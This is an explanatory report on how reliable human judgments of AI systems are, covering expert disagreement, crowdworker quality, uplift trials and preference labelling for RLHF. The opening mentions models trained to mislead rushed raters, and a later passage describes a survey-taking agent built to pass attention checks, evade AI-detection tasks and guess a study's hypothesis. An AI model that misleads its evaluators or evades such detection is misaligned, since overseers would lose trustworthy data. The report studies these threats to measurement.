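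This greatly weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading, at least for the reading task. It weakens less the finding that raters with ten minutes and no expertise are easy to fool. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and the original participants did accept more wrong answers from the trained model, however it had learned to write them.

### When pooling lay judgments works

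Pooling judgments can correct individual mistakes but not shared ones. If each person has a 70% chance of being right and they make their mistakes independently, a majority of nine people is right 90% of the time. If a common misconception lowers each person's chance to 40%, a majority of nine is right 27% of the time, and adding more people makes the majority even less accurate.

Pooled labels from non-experts can therefore be very reliable on tasks that most people do fairly well. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to measuring agreement between raters, cites research going back to 2008 that found this for general tasks such as judging whether a text is positive or negative. The evidence is much thinner for judgments about AI safety, and pooling helps little when individuals are only guessing. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025),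 non-experts did about as well as chance at telling AI-written articles from human ones, while the five experts were highly accurate. Their expertise came from frequently using ChatGPT for writing, which researchers can easily overlook when they recruit by profession.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested lay judges on questions with known answers. The judges chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic, read a debate in which two copies of an AI model argued for opposite sides, and chose again. Individual accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. When the researchers combined several judges' answers in a weighted vote, the vote's accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it.

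These results are some evidence on whether ordinary people judge well enough for debate to help, a question Irving and Askell left open in 2019. But the gain from pooling looks small, since individual judges improved by 16 percentage points and the weighted vote by 19. Guessing would be right half the time, so even the pooled judges did only moderately well. A group of lay judges who are wrong about a third of the time could not replace experts in a decision about a dangerous model.

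The crowd may be the better judge on questions about feelings. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) asked three communication experts and a varying number of crowdworkers to rate 200 conversations in which one person (not a chatbot) supported another. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The median kappa between pairs of experts was 0.58. The median between the crowd and the experts was 0.33 according to the paper's results table, but 0.20 according to its discussion section.

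Crowdworkers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of 21 measures. When experts considered a reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker often thought it validated the other person's emotions or showed understanding. Averaging the crowdworkers' scores did not close the gap. An hour of training also failed to close it for one set of conversations. Kumar and colleagues suspect that crowdworkers gave supporters credit for good intentions, while experts followed the definitions in the rubric.

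However, nine of the measures concerned the supporter's effort or the effect on the person seeking support, such as how far a reply would make that person feel understood. The support-seekers had rated the replies themselves, and on six of these nine measures the crowd was closer to their ratings than the experts were. The median kappa was 0.33 for the crowd and 0.11 for the experts. Kumar and colleagues warn that both the crowd and the support-seekers may have been generous. They could check this with a correlation, which is unaffected by constant differences in generosity. If the crowd's ratings still matched the support-seekers' more closely, they would be the better guide to how people feel, while the experts' ratings would be better for judging whether a reply follows professional standards.

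### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Comparing a crowd with "the experts" assumes that the experts agree with one another. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in mental health in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. They wrote prompts from imaginary users with problems of varying severity, such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD, and collected 360 answers from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes learning the rubric and comparing practice ratings. Each then independently rated every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

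Agreement was poor on every factor. The intraclass correlation, the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers, ranged from 0.087 for boundaries and ethical disclaimers to 0.295 for active listening. It was 0.186 for the severity of potential harm and 0.161 for its likelihood. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.40 are poor.

Jafari and colleagues report that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where their ratings were on average 0.60 and 0.57 points from the mean for the answer. However, the paper's own figures show marginally more disagreement about answers that might reinforce hallucinations (0.602, compared with 0.598 for suicide). The psychiatrists disagreed least about ADHD (0.46). The difference between suicide and ADHD was significant (p = 0.022), but this compares two of the most extreme of ten categories, and the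 difference is about 0.14 points on a five-point scale. The psychiatrists disagreed a lot in every category, and probably somewhat more about the most dangerous topics.

On boundaries, the psychiatrists agreed less than chance would predict, with a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.20. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when two ratings of the same answer are no closer than two ratings picked at random. Jafari and colleagues take the negative value to mean that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high, the others scored it low. A simpler explanation is that some psychiatrists gave consistently higher scores than others. If one gave every answer a 4 and another gave every answer a 2, they would never agree, while two ratings picked at random would match about half the time. Alpha would be strongly negative even though neither had ranked any answer above another.

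Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for boundaries, including 163 of the 170 that psychiatrist A gave a 4. In an interview afterwards, C explained that an answer earned a high score only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

The interviews linked such gaps to broader clinical outlooks. A looked first for direct harm and gave the highest ratings overall. B worried that a safe but cold answer would drive people away. C emphasised how little a chatbot knows about a user's culture and circumstances, and gave the lowest ratings. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is a matter of principle and that better measurement could not remove it.

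That seems at least partly right about boundaries, but the evidence is weaker for the rest. No psychiatrist rated the same answer twice, so nobody knows how consistent each was. If A's ratings would have changed a good deal a month later, some of the disagreement is noise. With only one psychiatrist per outlook, the study also can't separate the effect of the outlook from that of the person. The psychiatrists explained their judgments in interviews after they had finished rating, and people's explanations of their own judgments are not always accurate. All three trained in the United States and saw single replies instead of whole conversations.

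The harm ratings are especially hard to interpret. The paper says 5 is the best score on every factor, but later says higher harm scores mean more harm. C's average for severity was 4.73, so C rated the answers either nearly harmless or extremely harmful, depending on which definition applies. Either way, most of C's scores were close to the top of the scale. When all the answers get similar scores, small disagreements between raters make up most of the variation, and the intraclass correlation is low even if the raters never differ by much.

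A high agreement figure can mislead when most ratings fall into one category. In *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support*, Rahman, Badawi and colleagues (2026) had three clinicians rate 267 AI responses on seven dimensions and reported 96% exact agreement. But they first reduced the five-point ratings to two categories, inadequate (1 or 2) and adequate (3 to 5), and most of the responses had high scores. Three clinicians who each picked "adequate" at random 98.7% of the time, without reading the responses, would also all agree in 96% of cases. The paper also reports 100% majority agreement, which was guaranteed because at least two of any three people must agree when there are only two options.

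### How many experts does a panel need?

Averaging several experts' ratings makes the result more reliable. The Spearman-Brown formula says by how much:

reliability of the panel's mean = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of experts and ρ is the reliability of one expert's ratings. Averaging the experts' ratings doesn't change the variance between answers, but it divides the rest of the variance by k. The share of variance that comes from differences between answers therefore rises from ρ to ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k), which is the same formula rearranged.

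The reliabilities of 0.087 to 0.295 are for single psychiatrists. For the mean of all three, the formula gives a range of 0.22 to 0.56, which matches the values that Jafari and colleagues report. Reaching 0.8, a common target for reliability, would take 10 psychiatrists for active listening, 18 for the severity of harm, 21 for its likelihood and 42 for boundaries. These numbers are rough. For boundaries, the reported confidence interval implies anywhere from 29 to 75 psychiatrists, and three other psychiatrists might have agreed much more or much less.

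A developer that only wants to compare two models may need fewer experts. This version of the intraclass correlation treats differences in how strictly experts rate as disagreement, but those differences matter little when every expert rates both models.

The formula also doesn't show whether the mean is a sensible verdict. Suppose half of all psychiatrists would give an answer a 4 for boundaries because it refers the user to a doctor, and the other half would give it a 2 because it never says that it comes from an AI. Two panels of 42 would each produce a mean close to 3, even though no psychiatrist thinks the answer deserves a 3. A model trained on such means would learn that this answer is as good as one that everybody considers mediocre.

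Jafari and colleagues object to averaging for this reason. Their objection is strong when experts disagree about values, but weaker when the experts are estimating a fact. If five experts put the chance that an answer leads to self-harm at 1%, 2%, 2%, 4% and 6%, the average of 3% may be a better estimate than most of theirs, even though none of them gave it.

### Ways to combine expert judgments

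Before combining judgments, a team can remove the disagreements that come from unclear instructions. *Thomson* (2026), a report on building AI models, recommends checking the written guidelines for gaps before any expert starts practising with them. Otherwise, expensive experts spend time discovering that they interpret the same sentence differently.

In a consensus panel, experts discuss each answer until they agree on a rating. This works well when one of them knows something the others don't. But the most confident or most senior member may win the argument, and Jafari and colleagues worry that long discussion produces conformity instead of independent judgments. Carro and colleagues saw a version of this, apparently among AI judges. In panels of similar judges, those who were outnumbered were more likely to abandon a correct answer than to correct a wrong one. In diverse panels the pattern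 reversed. *Counting on Consensus* likewise warns that a uniform group of experts can agree because its members share a bias. A team can guard against these problems by recording everyone's rating before the discussion, and by checking whether a second panel gives some of the answers the same ratings.

In adjudication, which is cheaper, experts rate separately and another expert settles the cases where they differ. It suits factual questions, which even careful raters get wrong. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) cites a study of factual consistency that rechecked 80 examples on which its three best automated measures had all contradicted the human label, and found the label wrong in 35. The study picked examples where machines disagreed with people, so the error rate for ordinary examples would be much lower. An adjudicator who sees only the cases where people disagree with each other will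 miss the mistakes they all make. On a question like boundaries, adjudication also makes one person's outlook the standard. Most answers would pass if A settled the disputes, but hardly any would if C did.

The third option is to keep every rating. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats disagreement among experts as something a study should explain, and cites earlier work showing that majority votes can erase real differences between raters. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their clinical outlook before they begin rating, so that users of the data can see how ratings vary with it. They also suggest that a model should be more cautious, or hand over to a human, on topics where experts disagree most.

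Keeping every rating has drawbacks too, because it can preserve mistakes as though they were opinions. Caution is not always safe either. As Jafari and colleagues note, a chatbot that answers someone in crisis with a standard disclaimer may make things worse. And somebody still has to decide whether to release the model. A developer could set a rule in advance, such as treating an answer as unsafe if at least a quarter of experts consider it dangerous. But if 5 of 20 experts do, the 95% confidence interval for the share among all experts runs from about 9% to 49%, so the panel is far too small to apply the rule to a single answer.

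For disagreements about values, it may be cheaper to ask about the principle directly. A developer could survey several hundred psychiatrists once on whether a chatbot should always say that it is not a professional, then publish how they split and what it decided. Crowdworkers could then check whether answers include the reminder, since that takes no psychiatric training.

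## Inattentive, automated and self-selected participants

Some crowdworkers who are asked to check a chatbot's answers for a missing reminder do not read the answers. Psychologists encountered the same inattention after they moved much of their research from university laboratories to online platforms, where they can recruit hundreds of paid strangers within days. AI researchers now hire many of their raters on the same platforms.

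People who click at random usually make an effect look smaller. If 70% of people prefer model A's answers but 30% of the raters choose at random, the observed preference falls to 64%. When a survey counts something rare, random answers make it look more common. Suppose 2% of chatbot users have stopped a medicine on a chatbot's advice. If one respondent in ten picks yes or no at random, the survey's estimate will be about 7%.

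### Differences between platforms

Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, gave the same survey to 2,729 people from five sources. They counted participants as high-quality only if they failed at most one of five attention checks, spent at least three minutes on the survey, passed several tests for duplicate accounts and nonsense comments, and did not admit that their own data were poor.

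| Source | High-quality participants | Cost of each one | Correlation between two answers to the same question | Surveys taken in the past year (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 68% | $1.90 | 0.87 | 170 |
| CloudResearch | 62% | $2.00 | 0.87 | 800 |
| Qualtrics | 53% | $8.17 | 0.88 | 50 |
| University students | 53% | course credit | 0.69 | 3 |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) | 26% | $4.36 | 0.54 | 130 |

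On the paid platforms, sharing a location with another participant was enough to fail the test, so although only 26% of MTurk's workers passed, some of the rest may still have given useful answers. The correlations, which are easier to interpret, come from asking people twice, 21 questions apart, whether the government should invest in green energy. Few people change their minds about that within ten minutes, so a correlation of 0.54 suggests a lot of careless answering. CloudResearch also drew its participants from MTurk but admitted only vetted workers, which suggests that screening can make a large difference.

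The last column shows how experienced some participants are. Someone who takes 800 surveys a year may recognise a standard experiment and know what the researcher hopes to find. Prolific, CloudResearch and MTurk participants needed at least 100 earlier surveys to take part, which raises their medians.

Some participants also lie to get into a study. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes people buying and selling MTurk worker identities on Facebook. Lying matters most when researchers recruit from a rare group. If 1% of a platform's members are nurses, and 2% of the others would pretend to be nurses for a well-paid task, about two thirds of the "nurses" who sign up will be impostors. A developer that recruits expert raters by asking people their profession may therefore get a panel of mostly non-experts.

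Honest, attentive participants can still be unrepresentative. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) found that attitudes toward AI differed substantially between a Prolific sample and a nationally representative one, although the Prolific sample closely matched the census on age and sex.

### What attention checks miss

Shimoni and Axelrod (2025), in *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data*, gave 660 workers eight questions about their phone use, a reworded version of each, and five attention checks. Nearly everyone correctly subtracted 12 from 17, but only about 40% of ordinary workers also agreed that someone who runs a marathon in extreme heat is likely to be tired and that a student who fails a very important exam is likely to be upset. Fewer than 20% passed those checks and also strongly disagreed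 that a person diagnosed with cancer is likely to feel glad.

Among workers recruited without any requirements, the average correlation between a person's answers to the original and reworded questions was 0.11, so the answers were almost unrelated. Excluding everyone who failed the arithmetic, marathon or exam checks raised the correlation only to 0.16. Adding the cancer question as a check raised it more, but it stayed below 0.5. The correlation was about 0.7 among "master workers", a group that Amazon selects for past performance. Requiring a 95% approval rating, a common filter, made no clear difference.

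One likely reason is that a worker who agrees with everything passes the marathon and exam questions. That worker fails the cancer question because its right answer is at the other end of the scale. In a safety study, a rater who calls every answer safe will pass every check that uses a harmless answer, so some checks need to use obviously dangerous answers.

Excluding participants who fail attention checks also changes the makeup of the sample. *Systems Perspective of Amazon Mechanical Turk for Organizational Research* cites evidence that women, older adults, professionals and students are more likely to pass. If those groups also judge safety differently, a stricter check will change the study's result as well as reduce noise, which is another reason to preregister the exclusion rule.

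### Participants who use AI

Researchers used to rely on written answers to expose bots and careless workers, because clicking at random could not produce a sensible paragraph. That check stopped working once language models could write the paragraph. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid MTurk workers a dollar each to summarise medical abstracts (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*). They trained a program to tell ChatGPT's summaries from human ones and applied it to the 46 summaries they received. It classified 21 (46%) as AI-written, or 15 (33%) counting only near-certain classifications. The team had also recorded keystrokes to check the program's results, and it labelled all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting as human.

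Because there were so few summaries, the 95% intervals for the two figures together run from 20% to 61%. The task also made using AI unusually tempting, since it was tedious and ChatGPT could do it easily. Still, the workers were using AI within months of its becoming popular.

More recently, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 58 had done so to evaluate a model's outputs, and 44 had noticed workers using AI. Six of those 44 had kept at least some AI-written answers in their data and treated them like any others. Workers probably use AI more often than researchers notice, because researchers mostly spotted it by its style, which careful prompting can disguise. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted using AI to fill in parts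 of this survey.

An AI agent can also take a whole survey by itself. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one from OpenAI's o4-mini model and gave it an invented age, income, education and home state for each survey. The agent kept track of its earlier answers, paused as if reading, and made occasional typing mistakes. It failed only ten of 6,000 attempts at standard attention checks. Researchers sometimes try to detect AI with tasks that are easy for AI and hard for people, such as reciting the Constitution, but the agent declined 98% of these. It also correctly guessed the purpose of one political experiment in 85% to 96% of trials, depending on the version. An agent that can guess a study's purpose could produce data that falsely confirm the researcher's hypothesis.

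Westwood showed what an agent can do, not how many are taking surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up a false account on a platform that monitors its members over time. (One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it.)

Two estimates of how common AI agents are in online surveys differ. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a preprint from April 2026, tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It reports agents in 11% to 16% of responses on MTurk and at most 1% on every other platform. Most of the agents it detected looked like old-fashioned scripted bots, and differences in quality between human participants mattered several times more than agents did. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports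 that between 6% and 41% of participants failed its tests for AI, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person.

Neither count is conclusive. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific funded the first study and supplied its detector, which outsiders cannot examine. In a trial run, the detector correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI, but these came from only five systems, and an agent built to evade it might succeed. In the second study, the comparison with people tested in person may be misleading, because a distracted person at home could fail a test that an attentive person in a laboratory would pass. Both studies found that the choice of platform matters a great deal.

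### Model judgments labelled as human

A psychologist who unknowingly collects AI answers gets bad data about people. An AI developer also risks collecting answers from the model it is testing. Suppose a developer wants to know how often its automated safety judge agrees with people, and the true figure is 70%. If 40% of the human raters copy their verdicts from the same model, the measured agreement will be 82%. The extra 12 points come from comparing the model with itself, but they might lead the developer to replace its human raters with the model.

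Copied answers also defeat the usual quality checks. Raters who consult the same model will agree with one another, which raises inter-rater reliability, but they will also share the model's mistakes, so a majority vote cannot correct those mistakes. If the developer trains its next model on these labels, the new model will learn the old one's errors as if they were human preferences.

Most of the evidence about workers' use of AI concerns written answers. Choosing the better of two short replies takes a few seconds, so a worker gains little by asking a chatbot. Workers are more tempted to ask one when the replies are long or technical, which is also when a developer most needs an independent human opinion.

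Researchers can record keystrokes and pasting, or block pasting, but a worker can still read a chatbot's answer on a phone and type it in. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes scoring workers statistically on the information they add beyond what a model's answers contain. Two workers who read the comments they are rating will agree on some that the model got wrong, whereas the model's labels fully explain the agreement between two workers who copy it. This can catch simple copying, but catching cleverer cheating may take many items with verified answers.

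### Controls who use AI anyway

In an uplift trial, the participants most likely to cause trouble by using AI are those in the control group. Researchers call this contamination. Suppose AI raises a task's success rate from 20% to 30%, and a fifth of the controls secretly use it and get the full benefit. The control group's success rate will be 22%, so the true difference of 10 points will appear as 8. If some people in the AI group don't use it, the difference shrinks further:

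observed effect = true effect × (share of the AI group using AI − share of controls using AI)

If contamination shrinks an effect by a fifth, the trial needs about 56% more people, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. In a misuse trial, contamination can also make a dangerous model look safe. Suppose the developer's threshold is an uplift of ten points and the upper end of the trial's interval is nine. If a fifth of controls used AI, the data are compatible with a true uplift of just over 11 points.

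A team that measures how many people used AI can estimate the true effect by dividing the measured effect by the term in brackets, if AI helps the rule-breakers about as much as everyone else. But control participants who break the rules may well be those who expect AI to help them most, so it is better to prevent rule-breaking. The Active Site team tried to do this by restricting its control group to the internet without AI.

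### METR's developer trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR that kept contamination low. The team paid 16 experienced programmers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. Each programmer listed real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss decided whether the programmer could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers recorded their screens and reported their own working time.

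The 136 tasks with AI allowed took the programmers 19% longer than the 110 without it, after adjusting for predicted difficulty (95% interval 2% to 39% longer). The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed that it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

The team found three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 screen recordings, too few to matter much. When AI was allowed, programmers didn't use it in about 16% of the recorded tasks. By the formula above, the slowdown on tasks where they used AI would be about 24%, assuming AI would have had the same effect on the tasks where they chose not to use it.

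The result is imprecise because the study had only 16 programmers, and it applies to early-2025 tools in large projects that the programmers knew very well. Becker and colleagues warn against generalising to unfamiliar or smaller projects. Biased reporting of times is unlikely to explain the slowdown, because the programmers believed that AI was helping and would presumably have erred in its favour.

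METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that tasks with AI took 18% less time among the returning programmers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the new ones (15% less to 9% more). It considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and a pay cut to $50 an hour probably made refusals more common. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

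For example, suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. AI would save one hour on seven of them and seven hours on the other three, or 28% of the total time. If the programmer keeps those three out of the trial, the measured saving is 10%. The comparison between tasks with and without AI is still fair, but it covers only the tasks that AI helps with least.

Some programmers also failed to finish tasks after learning that they had to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. This undermines the comparison, because if people abandon the tasks that are slowest by hand, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it is. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

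METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates. This is plausible because most of these problems bias the estimates downward. But nobody knows how much larger it is, because programmers held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, and the 2025 trial showed that such expectations can be badly wrong.

METR is considering fixed tasks, which would stop people from choosing convenient ones, and shorter experiments with higher pay. It could also assign each programmer to work either always or never with AI, but that would make more people refuse to take part and would reduce statistical power. Misuse trials usually have fixed tasks, but they still depend on finding people who will work for days or weeks without AI, and those people may become less typical as AI use becomes routine.

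### Belief in AI's help

People in an uplift trial always know whether they have a chatbot, whereas a drug trial can hide who gets the drug by giving the control group a placebo. Participants with a chatbot may persist longer because they expect to succeed, or try less hard because they expect the AI to do the work. Those without one may be disappointed and give up early. Hiding the groups from the graders, as OpenAI and Active Site did, prevents biased grading but not these effects.

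Beliefs distort self-reports more directly. If METR had only asked its 16 programmers whether AI helped, it would have reported a 20% time saving instead of a 19% slowdown. Accurate self-reports can mislead too, because AI encourages people to do extra work that was not worth doing before. Someone who builds five unnecessary charts in an hour has worked much faster without producing much of value. In a later survey, METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and the value of the work separately.

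A study can measure the effect of belief by adding a third group with a sham AI, which participants think is a capable model but which gives no useful help. If 10% succeeded without AI, 14% with the sham and 25% with the real model, belief would account for four of the 15 percentage points and the model's advice for the other 11. The deception might work for software that supposedly adjusts a task in the background, but people who spend an hour talking to a useless chatbot will notice that it isn't a capable model.

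A developer may not want to remove the effect of belief entirely. An attacker who has AI also knows it, so any confidence the model gives them is part of the danger. But the control group's disappointment at being randomly assigned to work without AI makes the uplift look larger than it is, because attackers without AI haven't had that experience.

A simpler design gives one group the new model and the other an older, publicly available one, without telling participants which they have. Everyone then expects help, and the controls have less reason to use another AI in secret. The trial measures how much more the new model would help an attacker than the models already available, which is often what a developer needs to know before releasing it. It cannot measure the total uplift from AI, and participants may guess which model they have from the quality of its answers.

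## Preference labelling: what agreement rates mean

Even attentive raters who do their own work often disagree about which of two AI answers is better. Developers usually report an agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two raters choose the same answer. A low rate may mean that the raters made mistakes, that they want different things, or that the answers were similar in quality. The explanation matters because developers train models on these choices.

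### From choices to rewards

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard process has three steps:

1. A rater reads a prompt and two or more answers, and picks the best one.
2. The developer fits a reward model, a program that gives every answer a score, so that its scores predict the raters' choices.
3. The developer trains the language model to write answers that get higher scores.

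For the second step, developers usually use the Bradley-Terry model, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out:

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the two answers' scores. The probability that a rater chooses A is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A leads by 1, and 88% if A leads by 2. Fitting the reward model means adjusting the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible. If 84% of raters choose A, the best-fitting lead is ln(0.84/0.16), or about 1.66.

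The formula has no term for the rater, so A gets the same lead whether the other 16% misread the question or sincerely prefer B. In both cases, the third step pushes the language model towards A.

Random mistakes do limited damage because they shrink the lead without reversing it. If one label in ten flips at random, A's share falls from 84% to 77% and its lead from 1.66 to 1.22. Wu (2026) tested this in *Aligning to Illusions* by randomly swapping labels in Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset (HH), a widely used early collection of preferences, before training. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average lead in a small reward model, while halving it in a larger one took 33%. Accuracy on held-out pairs fell little at first, by less than one percentage point with 10% of labels swapped.

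Wu takes this as a warning that accuracy does not show the damage. But a smaller lead is not necessarily harmful, since halving every score leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. It is more worrying that the small model trained with 10% of labels swapped ranked 11% of test pairs differently from the original model, although retraining on clean data might also have changed some of these rankings.

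Mistakes that follow a pattern are worse than random ones. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest leads, the reward models learned almost nothing useful. Real raters would do less harm, since people who can't decide between two answers still pick the better one about half the time. But if raters habitually favour long answers, the reward model will learn to treat length as part of quality.

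### Who agreed with whom

According to *DMoERM* (2024), early preference datasets generally had agreement rates of 60% to 75%. The two most familiar figures, both from 2022, measure different kinds of agreement. OpenAI's labellers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. For the HH dataset, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the company's crowdworkers about 63% of the time. In Wu's recent study, 50 new participants chose between pairs of HH answers and matched the existing labels 56% of the time.

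To interpret such figures, suppose every pair has one correct answer, and each rater independently finds it with probability q. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is:

q² + (1 − q)²

An agreement rate of 73% implies that q, the probability that a rater is right, is about 0.84, so each rater would be right considerably more often than raters agree with each other.

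| Who was compared | Agreement | Accuracy of each, if all disagreement is error |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT labellers with one another | 73% | 84% |
| Anthropic researchers with crowdworkers | 63% | 75% |
| Wu's participants with HH labels | 56% | 67% |

The last column assumes that both sides are equally accurate. If Anthropic's researchers were always right, the crowdworkers' accuracy would be 63% instead of 75%.

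Now suppose nobody makes mistakes, but on every pair 84% of people sincerely prefer one answer and 16% prefer the other. Two random people are both in the majority 71% of the time and both in the minority 3% of the time, so they agree 73% of the time, as before. A third possibility is that 46% of pairs have an obvious winner and the rest are so close that everyone picks at random, which also gives 73% agreement.

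Some researchers instead use an algorithm to estimate the share of wrong labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts it at 39% for HH, 48% for SHP, another human-labelled dataset, and under 4% for a third, HelpSteer. Because no one is asked to choose again, this method cannot show whether a label flagged as suspicious was a slip or a minority opinion.

### Asking the same person twice

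Repeat ratings can distinguish between some of these explanations. A rater who sees the same pairs again will match her earlier choices 73% of the time if all the disagreement comes from random slips, and every time if it all comes from stable differences in taste.

Most cases will be somewhere in between. Let b be the agreement between different people and s the agreement of people with themselves. If slips are independent and about equally common for everyone, the agreement rate without any slips would be:

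½ + ½ × (2b − 1) / (2s − 1)

For example, if b is 73% and s is 85%, two people who made no accidental errors would agree about 83% of the time. About 17 of the 27 percentage points of disagreement would remain, so most of the disagreement would reflect real differences.

Few studies of AI answers have collected the necessary data. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared answers that drew on their personal information with answers that did not. Ten of them returned three days later and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. Agreement was 74% when they had originally called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", but with so few comparisons this difference could easily be chance. Participants could also choose "about the same", and switching to that option apparently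 counted as a change, so agreement would probably have been higher with a forced choice.

Taken at face value, 68% self-agreement means that each choice departs from the person's usual preference about 20% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). It is also lower than the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's labellers. People can't really agree with others more than with themselves, so the two tasks must have differed in difficulty. To use the formula, a developer needs to measure both rates on the same items.

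The largest repeat study is on a different subject, kidney allocation. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their characteristics shuffled. Of the 1,410 people who started, 404 completed at least three sessions. Their answers differed from their own most common choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case, and they were least consistent when many considerations conflicted. An earlier study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), found rates of 10% to 18% for controversial cases. Both ranges may be a little low for ordinary crowdwork, at least if careless people were more likely to drop out.

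They also question whether every change is an error. Some participants seemed to settle on a simpler rule over the sessions, using fewer of the patients' characteristics, while others changed haphazardly. Someone who changes her mind after thinking harder about who should get a kidney has not made an error, and a developer would presumably want her later answer. Consistent repeat ratings don't guarantee careful judgment either, because a rater who always picks the longer answer without reading either one will be perfectly consistent.

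### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for accidental repeats in PRISM, an existing dataset in which people rated AI answers from 1 to 100. They found 683 cases where one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of these (20%), the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The paper also reports an average difference of 23.7 points across all 683 cases, which is hard to reconcile with 80% of them differing by less than 15.

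The team then examined PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful requests were. On three pairs of requests that the team considered equivalent, 17% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points within a pair. In the most extreme case, a rater gave 100 to a request for overriding a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to one for maximising its power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Both are dangerous, but the second sounds more like an engineering goal, so the rater may have been responding to more than the wording.

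The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the rest. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency. Another explanation is that a strict rater who scores nearly every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Filtering for consistency would then select strict raters without making the verdicts more accurate. A developer can check for this by repeating items and comparing the consistency of strict and lenient raters on those that both groups score near the middle of the scale.

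### Preferences formed while answering

Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion about. The political scientist Philip Converse found that on some issues, the same people's answers at different times were only weakly related. Psychologists later showed that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever seems relevant. For example, they choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" rather than a "10% mortality rate". Ghafouri and colleagues argue that preference labelling has the same weakness, especially for questions about values, but they accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

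Wu's human experiment tested how firmly raters hold their preferences. Each of the 50 participants compared 20 pairs of HH answers. After four of the choices, they had to justify their decision on a page that showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants explicitly objected to only 9% of these 200 swaps, and many wrote reasons for preferring the answer they had rejected.

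This shows that people have a weak memory of their choices between unfamiliar texts, or little attachment to them. It does not show that the original choices were poor, and no real labelling platform swaps people's choices. The 91% figure also overstates how many people were fooled, since 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and someone who noticed a swap may have taken it for a technical fault.

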